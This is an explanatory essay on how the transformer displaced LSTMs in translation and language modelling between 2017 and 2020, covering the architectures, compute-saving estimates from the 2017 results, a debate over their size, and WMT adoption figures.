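# How transformers displaced LSTMs, 2017 to 2020, and what kind of precedent it is

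## Recurrent networks, attention and the transformer

The transformer is a neural network architecture for sequences such as text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Within about three years it had become the standard design for translation and for language modelling, which is the task of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It replaced long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network design from the 1990s. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size state forward.

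People who forecast AI progress cite the switch from LSTMs to transformers as the clearest case of a new architecture overtaking an established one, but they disagree about what kind of case it is. Capability may have jumped in 2017, or the field may have moved to a design that gains more from additional computing power, so that its advantage grew as budgets grew. The two accounts lead to different expectations about the next change of architecture, and choosing between them requires knowing how both designs work and how researchers measure the gap.

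### One step of an LSTM

A neural network multiplies its inputs by matrices of adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters) and passes the results through simple non-linear functions. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs fit the data. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every position of the sequence. At step $t$, it combines the current input $x_t$ with the previous output $h_{t-1}$ to produce $h_t$. The simplest recurrent networks learn poorly from long sequences because of the vanishing gradient problem, in which the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to fade.

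The LSTM counters the fading with a memory cell $c_t$, which changes by addition instead of starting afresh at each step. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, give the equations of the common version. Without the optional "peephole" terms, which link the cell directly to the gates, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{new content}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
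f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $W$, $R$ and $b$ are learned weights, $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The input gate sets how much new content enters the cell, the forget gate sets how much old content stays, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content appears in the output. When $f_t$ is 1 and $i_t$ is 0, the cell's content stays the same. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $h$ as a fast state, which changes completely at every step, and $c$ as a slow one, which retains information for longer. The network carries only $h$ and $c$ forward from one step to the next.

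The LSTM was a mature design by the mid-2010s. Greff and colleagues compared the standard cell with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that none of the variants was significantly better. This suggests that rearranging the gates further would have gained little.

The term $R\,h_{t-1}$ appears in each of the first four equations, so no gate at step $t$ can be computed until step $t-1$ is complete. Training on a text of $n$ tokens therefore takes $n$ sequential steps, however many processors are available. Engineers could still process many sentences in parallel, although Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits this for long sequences. Engineers could also put each layer of a deep network on its own graphics processor (GPU). Sutskever, Vinyals and Le did this in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) with a four-layer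 LSTM translator, using four more GPUs for the output vocabulary. Speed rose from about 1,700 words per second on one GPU to 6,300 on eight, less than a fourfold gain, and training took about ten days.

LSTMs require modest computation, since the amount grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But as *An overview of neural architectures for self-supervised audio representation learning* (2025) notes, LSTMs are slow to train on parallel hardware because their steps must run in order.

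The other constraint is memory. The network must carry whatever it needs from the first page of a text to the last in $c$ and $h$, which are the same size for ten tokens as for ten thousand. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, illustrates the effect with two tests. An LSTM predicts rare words worse than the paper's redesigned version does, a gap the paper attributes to limited storage. It also has trouble scanning a list for the item most similar to a given one, because it struggles to revise a stored value when a better match appears.

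### Translation with two recurrent networks, and the attention of 2014

A translation seldom has the same length as its source. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) dealt with this by joining two recurrent networks, and Sutskever and colleagues built their LSTM system on the same plan a few months later. An encoder reads the source sentence $x$, and its final state serves as a summary $v$. A decoder starts from the summary and produces the translation $y$ one word at a time, each word depending on the summary and on the words before it:

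$$p(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The system built by Sutskever and colleagues stored its summary as 8,000 numbers, a $c$ and an $h$ for each cell in four layers of 1,000 cells. The distance between corresponding words mattered a great deal in such a network. When they fed in the source sentence backwards, which put its first words near the first words of the translation, the score on BLEU (a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations) rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They could not fully explain the gain, but they believed that the short distances at the start of the sentence made the rest easier to learn.

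Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length summary was the bottleneck. Their encoder keeps one vector $h_j$ for every source word, and the decoder draws on all of them afresh for each word it produces. Before output word $i$, a small network $a$ compares the decoder's state $s_{i-1}$ with each $h_j$ and returns a score. An exponential function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weighted sum goes to the decoder:

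$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad \text{context}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

This weighted lookup is called attention. In one example, the French translation of "European Economic Area" begins with *zone*, and when the model produces that word, the largest weight falls on "Area", the last word of the English phrase.

On English-to-French, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the network with attention scored much higher than the one without it, 26.75 BLEU against 17.82. Even a version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored higher, at 21.50. The network without attention did much worse as sentences grew longer, while the best network with attention did not, even at 50 words and more. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of attention, since the encoder with attention also read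 the sentence in both directions. The recurrent units were a simpler gated type, not LSTMs.

Attention soon became a regular part of LSTM translators. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a system with eight LSTM layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder and attention between them. It also had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Without these, LSTM stacks worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Because LSTMs process a sentence step by step, a stack of encoder layers reading in both directions would have kept no more than two GPUs busy at a time, so only the bottom layer read both ways.

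In the same year a team that included Jakob Uszkoreit of Google used attention without a recurrent network. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) presents a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model uses attention to align the words of the two sentences, and an optional component applies attention within each sentence, so that every word draws on the others around it. This is self-attention, an idea the paper attributes to Cheng and colleagues. A small correction for the distance between words supplies some information about word order, and the model can process all positions in parallel. According to *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018), the model led its benchmark with about a tenth of the parameters of its rivals. A year later Uszkoreit and seven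 others wrote the transformer paper. According to its note on contributions, he proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention.

### What the transformer does

The transformer's attention works on three sets of vectors. Each position that seeks information has a query, and each position that offers information has a key, which the query meets, and a value, which is what the lookup returns. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ as the length of a key, Vaswani and colleagues define:

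$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ holds the score of every query against every key. The softmax applies the same exponential weighting as in 2014, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scoring differs from the formula of Bahdanau and colleagues in that a plain dot product replaces the small network $a$. This is much faster in practice because it can be computed as matrix multiplication, for which highly optimised code exists. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, scores at $d_k = 64$ would typically spread about 8 either side of zero, nearly all the weight would fall on one position, and training would receive almost no signal about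 the rest.

A single lookup averages everything into one vector. The transformer therefore runs several lookups side by side, each with its own learned projections of the queries, keys and values:

$$\text{head}_i = \text{Attention}(QW_i^Q, KW_i^K, VW_i^V), \qquad \text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1,\dots,\text{head}_h)\,W^O$$

The base model has eight attention heads of 64 dimensions each, which together require about as much computation as one head of 512. Translation quality on the development data was 0.9 BLEU lower with one head, and it was also lower with 32.

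Attention takes no account of order: shuffle the input words, and each word receives the same result as before. The recurrent network had word order for free, since it read the words in sequence. The transformer needs a substitute, and Vaswani and colleagues add to each word's vector a code for its position $pos$, made of sine and cosine waves of different lengths:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right)$$

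Here $i$ numbers the pairs of dimensions in the vector, and $d$ is the vector's length. Position codes learned during training gave nearly identical results.

The full model has six encoder and six decoder layers. Each layer contains self-attention and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, with residual connections around both. The decoder layers also contain attention over the encoder's output, which serves the same purpose as in Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 work. A mask in the decoder's self-attention blocks all later positions, so no prediction can use the word it is supposed to predict. Because of the mask, the model can train on all the words of a known translation at once, but it still generates new translations word by word.

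The transformer kept the encoder and decoder of Google's 2016 LSTM translator, along with the attention between them, the residual connections and the splitting of words into pieces. It replaced the recurrence with self-attention and position codes. Two other translation systems, ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (2017), had already replaced recurrence with convolution, in which each position combines a small window of neighbours.

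### Recurrence, convolution and self-attention compared

Vaswani and colleagues compare the layer types in three ways. In the table, $n$ is the length of the sequence, $d$ is the length of each position's vector, and $k$ is the width of the convolution window. $O(n)$ means growth in proportion to $n$, and $O(1)$ means a constant. The longest path is the number of steps a signal takes between the two most distant positions. Shorter paths make long-range relations easier to learn.

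| Measure | Recurrent | Convolutional | Self-attention | Self-attention within a window of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | $O(nd^2)$ | $O(knd^2)$ | $O(n^2d)$ | $O(rnd)$ |
| Sequential steps | $O(n)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Longest path | $O(n)$ | $O(\log_k n)$ | $O(1)$ | $O(n/r)$ |

The figure for convolution applies to windows with gaps that widen from layer to layer. With ordinary windows, the path requires about $n/k$ layers.

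For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of length 512, self-attention takes about 1.3 million multiplications by this count and a recurrent layer about 13 million. The advantage disappears at 512 tokens and reverses beyond that. Each transformer layer also has a feed-forward network, which adds a term of order $n \cdot d^2$, the same order as the recurrent layer's total. A transformer layer therefore doesn't clearly require less arithmetic, but it suits parallel hardware better because it takes 1 sequential step instead of 50.

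The transformer's shorter paths between words were a bigger change from plain LSTM language models than from LSTM translators with attention. The translators already had a direct link from each output word to every source word, so long paths remained only inside the encoder and inside the decoder. Plain language models had no such link because they had no separate source sentence.

### How researchers measure the difference

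BLEU counts how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in human reference translations and deducts points for output that is too short. Scores from different publications are not always comparable. Sutskever and colleagues found that the best system of a 2014 competition scored 35.8 on the official site and 37.0 with their own script. A higher BLEU score also does not guarantee a better translation. Wu and colleagues raised their scores with another round of training, but human judges saw no improvement.

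For language models the usual measure is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually follows, the error is $-\log p$, and the loss over a text of $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both $L$ and perplexity. Both depend on how the text is split into tokens, so perplexity per word piece can't be compared with perplexity per word. Perplexity can also worsen while BLEU improves. In the transformer paper, a training technique that makes the model less confident worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 but raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8.

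A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and training compute is the number of FLOPs that a training run uses. Vaswani and colleagues estimated it by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and the speed that each GPU can sustain. Their base model ran for 12 hours on eight GPUs, each at an assumed 9.5 trillion operations per second, which gives $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. This method counts the time a chip spends waiting as work, so it can overstate the arithmetic that a recurrent network needs.

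Loss tends to fall with training compute $C$ along a power law:

$$L = E + A \cdot C^{-a}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ sets the height of the curve, and $a$ is the scaling exponent. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part, $L - E$, by 21% at $a = 0.1$ and by 29% at $a = 0.15$. Researchers estimate $E$ first and subtract it, so an error in $E$ carries over into their estimate of $a$. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set $E$ at 1.9 for their comparison of LSTMs and transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

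Researchers express the gap between two designs as a single number by measuring how much compute one saves over the other. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used an early form of this idea, called "effective compute". It compared the compute used to train 2018 models with the compute that 2012 methods would have needed to reach the same level, given more data, more parameters and some tuning but no other improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the "compute-equivalent gain" by finding a smaller model with the improvement that beats a larger one without it, then taking the difference in their training compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$.

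The power law shows why it has to be a function. Suppose that the old design follows $E + A\,C^{-a}$ and the new one $E + B\,C^{-b}$. Setting the losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the power of $C$ cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as compute increases, so a claim such as "ten times more efficient" is meaningful only at a stated scale. Researchers disagree about whether exponents differ between architectures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted curves to published results, judged changes in the exponent negligible and left them out of its main model, but Gundlach and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers and found a difference.

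### Three patterns that people call a discontinuity

A jump in level is a sudden improvement worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological trends, measures these jumps in years. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year. If it stands at 800 five years later, 100 years of progress have arrived in 5, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The survey calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

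A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of improvement. Land speed records, for example, show no jump of more than ten years' progress when measured against a single linear trend, but their rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

The exponents describe how loss falls with compute, so a difference between them shows up over time only because compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models, and suggest that much of what looks like steady progress in methods may follow from this growth.

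An invented example shows how two designs can differ in exponent without a jump. Suppose $E = 1.5$, the old design follows $L = 1.5 + 2\,C^{-0.1}$, and the new one follows $L = 1.5 + 2\,C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is compute in units of the largest budget in year 0. Budgets grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | Largest budget | Loss, old design | Loss, new design | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
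| −4 | 0.01 | 4.67 | 5.49 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 4.02 | 4.33 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.09 | 2.92 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.21 | 10 |

If laboratories always use the better design, their best loss falls from 4.67 to 4.02, 3.50, 2.92, 2.50 and 2.21. Nothing in this series stands out. The year 2 result comes one year earlier than it would have with the old design, which is a tenth of the lead AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The reducible loss does now fall faster, by 29% every two years instead of 21%. By year 6 the new design is ten times as efficient by the measure in the last column, but efficiency did not rise tenfold on any single date.

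The outcome depends on when the switch happens. If nobody had thought of the new design until year 6, the best loss would have dropped at once from 2.50 to 2.21, which the old design would have reached only in year 9. This three-year jump would have been larger if the discovery had come later. A new design with the same exponent and a lower $A$ would instead produce a one-time drop when adopted and leave the slope unchanged. For the transformer, much therefore depends on where its curve crossed the LSTM's and how far past that point budgets already were in 2017.

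## The 2017 translation results and how much compute they saved

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translating English news into German and French. The tasks come from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition whose data became a standard benchmark. The German training set has about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the French one has 36 million. All the scores in the comparison come from the newstest2014 test set.

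"Attention Is All You Need" describes two sizes of the model. The base model has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps. The big model has 213 million parameters, with vectors twice as long, a feed-forward network twice as wide and 16 attention heads, and it trained for 300,000 steps. Each step covered about 25,000 tokens of English and about 25,000 of translation. Both models trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the base model for 12 hours and the big one for 3.5 days.

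### The systems in the comparison

The main recurrent rival was GNMT, Google's LSTM translator from 2016. For French, Wu and colleagues trained it for about six days on 96 K80 GPUs, an older chip, and then for about three more days with reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score directly. GNMT was still a reference point in 2019. *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, which describes a suite for timing AI hardware, includes it as the only recurrent network but notes that it translates German less accurately than the transformer.

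*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) presented ConvS2S, Facebook's convolutional translator, in May 2017, and the transformer paper followed in June. The best single model before the transformer was MoE ("mixture of experts"), a recurrent system with layers that activate only a few parts of a large network for each word.

Several systems appear in the comparison both as a single model and as an ensemble, which here combines the predictions of eight separately trained models at each word. An ensemble therefore takes eight times as much compute to train as one model.

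| System | German BLEU | German FLOPs | French BLEU | French FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 39.92 | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 40.46 | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| MoE | 26.03 | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 40.56 | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 41.16 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.29 | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
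| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.8 or 41.0 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

On German, the base model scored 0.9 points above the best ensemble, and the big model scored 2.0 points above it. On French, the base model scored below every rival in the table, and only the big model was competitive.

The big model's French score differs between versions of the paper by Vaswani and colleagues. The conference version has 41.0 in both the abstract and the results table. The current version has 41.8 in both places but still has 41.0 in the text of the results section. A separate abstract in the conference's records has 41.1, along with 27.5 for German and a model of 165 million parameters, which matches neither published size. The difference between 41.0 and 41.8 matters because the GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles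 scored between the two. The transformer beats every earlier single model on French at either score, but it beats the two ensembles only at 41.8.

### How precise the scores are

Differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point mean little here. Wu and colleagues trained eight copies of GNMT on French, and before reinforcement learning the copies averaged 38.95 while the best reached 39.37. Reinforcement learning then raised the ensemble's score by 0.8 points, but human judges saw no improvement. Even at 41.8, the big transformer leads the best ensemble on French by only 0.5 points.

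Scoring methods differ by more than that. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a big transformer that scored 43.2 on French by the customary method and 41.4 with SacreBLEU, a standardised scoring program. The same change lowered the German score by 0.7 points. The 2017 comparison therefore depends on the assumption that all the teams prepared and scored their output alike. The training data is also in some doubt. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* describes the transformer paper's German training set as a filtered version of the 2016 competition's data, but the transformer paper calls it the 2014 set. These problems are too small to overturn the two-point lead on German, but they make the French ranking uncertain.

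Training methods also affected the scores, so a gap between two teams' systems does not reflect architecture alone. In tests on separate German data, the base model lost 1.2 points when Vaswani and colleagues trained it without dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation. ConvS2S gained the same amount on German from using an ensemble of eight models.

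The current version of the paper adds a test outside translation, in which the model turns an English sentence into a tree of its phrases. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100. With about 40,000 training sentences, a four-layer transformer scored 91.3, against 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network that also treated the task as a kind of translation. With about 17 million additional sentences, the scores were closer, at 92.7 and 92.1. A recurrent network built specifically for such trees scored higher than the transformer, with 91.7 on the small training set and 93.3 in another variant.

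### From the results to a compute saving

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, Google's August 2017 announcement to a wider public, claimed that the transformer translated better and took less computation to train. The results table supports both claims, but the size of the saving depends on which rows are compared. The ratios below divide the training compute of each older system by that of a transformer. They omit the base model on French because its score was too low for a saving to be meaningful.

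| Older system | German, base transformer | German, big transformer | French, big transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 2.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| MoE | 6.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| GNMT | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 23 | 3.3 | 52 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 55 | 7.8 | 48 |

On German, the base model used 23 times less compute than the ConvS2S ensemble, the highest-scoring earlier system. On French, the big model used about 5 times less than the best earlier single model and 52 times less than the best ensemble. It outscored that ensemble only if its French score is taken as 41.8, since at 41.0 it was slightly worse.

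The ensembles account for most of the spread in the compute savings. Ensembling GNMT took eight times the compute and added 1.7 BLEU points on German, a small gain for that much compute even among recurrent networks. The single MoE model came within 0.3 points of the GNMT ensemble on German and 0.6 on French with about a ninth of the compute. Teams built ensembles to top the rankings, so the compute they used is a poor measure of how much a recurrent translator needed. Comparisons between single models are a better guide to the architecture, and the Transformer used five to six times less compute than the single MoE model.

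Even these ratios are not compute-equivalent gains as defined earlier, because the scores are unequal. The base transformer scored 1.3 points higher than MoE on German with a sixth of the compute. To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, we would have to know how much compute MoE needed to reach 27.3, and the table has no such run, so we can only guess. If MoE had improved by 1.7 points with each eightfold increase in compute, as GNMT did from its ensemble, it would have reached 27.3 at about 29 times the base transformer's compute. If it had improved by 1.2 points, as ConvS2S did, it would have needed about 55 times, so lowering the assumed improvement by half a point nearly doubles the estimate.

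The comparison lacked a scaling curve for the older designs. Vaswani and colleagues took the older systems' scores from earlier publications, with one size for each design, but tested the transformer at several sizes. On their German development data, it scored 23.7 with two layers, 25.3 with four, 25.8 with six and 25.5 with eight, and the big model reached 26.4. Researchers had already put considerable effort into recurrent translators. For *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) spent over 250,000 GPU hours on several hundred runs of the English-German task, about 370 times the GPU hours used to train one big transformer. They also point out that a single model typically took days to weeks of GPU time to train, which made exhaustive searches impractical.

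### The dispute over 10 and 100

The table became a point of contention in a 2021 written debate between AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how large an advance a single new idea can bring. Christiano read the table as showing that the transformer used about 100 times less compute on German and about 10 times less on French. The German figure surprised him, and Yudkowsky suggested having someone check it.

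No two rows of the table give Christiano's ratio of 100 on German, where the largest ratio is 55, and no two give the ratio of 10 on French. Both figures fit if Christiano compared the base transformer with the GNMT ensemble on German and the big transformer with a single model on French, then rounded to the nearest power of ten. In that case, the apparent tenfold difference between the languages comes mostly from comparing the transformer with an ensemble on German but with a single model on French.

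A reader of the debate recomputed the saving in several ways and got results ranging from no speed-up to a speed-up of more than 300 times. Replacing the ensembles with single models made the gain about ten times smaller. Dividing each system's BLEU score by its compute gave the base transformer an advantage of about 6 to 40 times and the big one about 1 to 6 times. As the reader noted, this measure is flawed. It also makes the base transformer about six times "better" than the big one, because the first points of BLEU take little compute and the last ones take a lot.

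The reader's highest figures come from an attempt to allow for those diminishing returns. The calculation compares how much BLEU each design gained per additional FLOP, going from the base to the big transformer and from one model to an ensemble for the older systems:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\Delta \text{BLEU}_{\text{transformer}} \,/\, \Delta C_{\text{transformer}}}{\Delta \text{BLEU}_{\text{older}} \,/\, \Delta C_{\text{older}}}$$

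With GNMT as the older system, German gives

$$\frac{1.1 \,/\, (2.0 \times 10^{19})}{1.7 \,/\, (1.6 \times 10^{20})} \approx 5$$

and French gives about 145, or 114 with the lower French score. The reader's own ranges were about 5 for German and 100 to 300 for French.

The French figure is so large partly because the base transformer did badly on French. It scored 38.1, and the big model improved on that by 3.7 points, compared with 1.1 on German. A better base model would have made the transformer look less efficient by this measure. The calculation also compares a larger network trained for longer with eight copies of the same network, a mismatch the reader acknowledged. I would put little weight on the figures above 100.

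The rest of the gap between the languages comes from how long each team trained. GNMT and MoE used about six times as much compute on French as on German, and ConvS2S about 16 times as much, in keeping with the larger French data set. The transformer used the same amount on both. The big model therefore saved no compute compared with a single GNMT on German but used a sixth as much on French, although its architecture and training time were the same for both languages.

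### What the FLOP estimates leave out

The compute figures are estimates. For GNMT on French, 96 GPUs running for six days at an assumed 2.8 trillion operations per second each give $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, which matches the figure in the table. That figure therefore omits the three days of reinforcement learning, although they contributed to the score of 39.92. If the same 96 GPUs ran throughout, GNMT used about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, which is about 9 times as much as the big transformer rather than 6.

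Counting waiting time as work, on the other hand, overstates the saving, because an LSTM makes its chips wait more. But a laboratory pays for its chips even while they wait, and measured in GPU-days the saving was larger still. GNMT took 576 GPU-days on French and the big transformer took 28, a ratio of about 20. Part of that gap came from the transformer's P100 chips, which were 3.4 times faster on the assumed speeds, rather than from the architecture.

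### ConvS2S had already dropped recurrence

ConvS2S had much of what made the transformer fast to train, because its convolutions also process all positions in parallel. Gehring and colleagues stacked the convolutions so that each position could draw on more of the sentence. Six layers with five-word windows covered 25 words. They also added position vectors to the word vectors, used residual connections and gave every decoder layer its own dot-product attention over the source sentence. The transformer's architecture differs from this design mainly in using self-attention instead of convolutions.

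ConvS2S scored about half a BLEU point higher than GNMT on each language, using 2.4 times less compute on German and slightly more on French. The transformer improved on ConvS2S by a larger margin, with the base model scoring 2.1 points higher on German using 2.9 times less compute, and the big model scoring 1.3 points higher on French, or 0.5 by the lower score, using 6.5 times less. Since ConvS2S also had no recurrence, removing recurrence was not enough by itself to produce the 2017 results. But training methods also differed, so it is hard to attribute the rest of the gain to self-attention alone.

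For German, the base transformer used one-seventh as much compute as a single GNMT model. ConvS2S had already cut compute by a factor of 2.4, and the transformer cut it by a further factor of 2.9. For French, ConvS2S had saved nothing over GNMT, so the whole reduction came with the transformer in June.

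## How fast the field switched, 2017 to 2020

The transformer paper appeared in June 2017. By the 2018 round of WMT, the main translation competition, most teams had adopted the design. Language modelling took about as long. ELMo, the last LSTM model that other researchers widely built on, came out in February 2018, and the leading models from June 2018 onwards were transformers. Google Translate took two to three years to switch, and even then it kept a recurrent network for half of the system. In 2019 LSTMs still ran speech recognition on some phones and two of the best-known game-playing systems.

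### The WMT competition, 2016 to 2019

Each year the WMT organisers give all teams the same news stories to translate, and human judges assess the output. The entries are a reasonable record of what translation researchers were using at the time.

In 2016 the field was still switching from phrase-based systems, which assemble translations from stored fragments, to recurrent networks. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports 102 entries from 24 institutions, counting a system once for each translation direction. The University of Edinburgh entered eight of the twelve directions with a neural encoder and decoder joined by attention (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016, *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*). Human judges ranked it first outright in four directions and placed it in the top group in three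 more. In the eighth, English to Russian, a rule-based system came first. WMT's list of system papers for that year includes phrase-based systems as well as neural ones from MetaMind and from New York University and Montreal, so the older method was still in regular use. According to *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), a paper from Google, recurrent translation then quickly became the de facto standard, and companies such as Baidu and Google adopted it for large systems.

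The 2017 WMT competition came slightly too early for the transformer. The news test set was released after 1 May, at most about six weeks before the transformer paper, and the conference took place on 7 and 8 September. *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes an entry typical of the period, an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention, built with the open-source toolkit OpenNMT. Charles University's contribution to a joint system that year was essentially the design that Bahdanau and colleagues had published in 2014.

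A year later, transformers had overtaken recurrent systems. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) classified 38 systems by method: 29 transformers, four recurrent systems with attention, three phrase-based systems and two rule-based ones. Transformers made up 76% of the classified systems and 88% of the neural ones. In the *Proceedings of the Third Conference on Machine Translation* (2018), the organisers of a separate task on biomedical texts gave the transformer as their example of a state-of-the-art method.

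The count is slightly simplified, because several teams combined designs. Edinburgh, the most successful entrant of 2016, combined two transformers with two deep recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish. For its other languages it used only recurrent networks, with a form of multi-head attention. Cambridge combined two transformer-like models with a recurrent model, a convolutional one and a phrase-based one, although the transformers probably determined most of the output. LMU Munich entered the same kind of shallow recurrent system as the year before, and Jadavpur University entered a recurrent system with one LSTM layer in the encoder and one in the decoder.

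For 2019 the organisers polled the teams instead. Teams reported using a transformer in more than 80% of the 61 responses, compared with 64% for back-translation, in which a team machine-translates text from the target language to create extra training pairs. The 2018 and 2019 figures for transformers are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from a classification of systems and the second from a survey whose responses did not exactly match the entries. Edinburgh had switched to transformers by 2019.

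A few recurrent systems remained in 2019, some of them for languages with little training data. The University of Maryland had entered transformers in 2018 but used LSTMs with attention for Kazakh in 2019. The University of Alicante combined two recurrent networks with two transformers, also for Kazakh. A team from Hyderabad began with an LSTM for Gujarati, which also had little training data, but switched to a transformer because the results were more promising.

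### Shared code and short training runs

Google released its transformer code in an open library, Tensor2Tensor, in the same month as the paper. By December 2017, Amazon's translation toolkit, Sockeye, offered recurrent, convolutional and transformer models. At the 2018 competition, teams also ran transformers in Marian and OpenNMT-py, though two entrants, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and PROMT, still used OpenNMT for recurrent networks. PyTorch, a general framework for building neural networks, added a ready-made transformer module only in August 2019, after most translation teams had switched.

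Teams could also start again quickly. RWTH Aachen trained transformers with 291 million parameters, more than the original big model had, on four GPUs in roughly eight days. A university group changing architecture needed new settings or a new toolkit, plus a week or two of computing time. It lost little by abandoning its old model, since it would have retrained for the next competition anyway.

Much of the surrounding work carried over as well. Microsoft's 2018 entry put a big transformer into an updated version of the training scheme that Edinburgh had used for its recurrent systems in 2017. The scheme included text preparation, back-translation, averaging several models, and using a second group of models to rerank candidate translations by scoring them from right to left. None of these steps depended on how the network processed a sentence.

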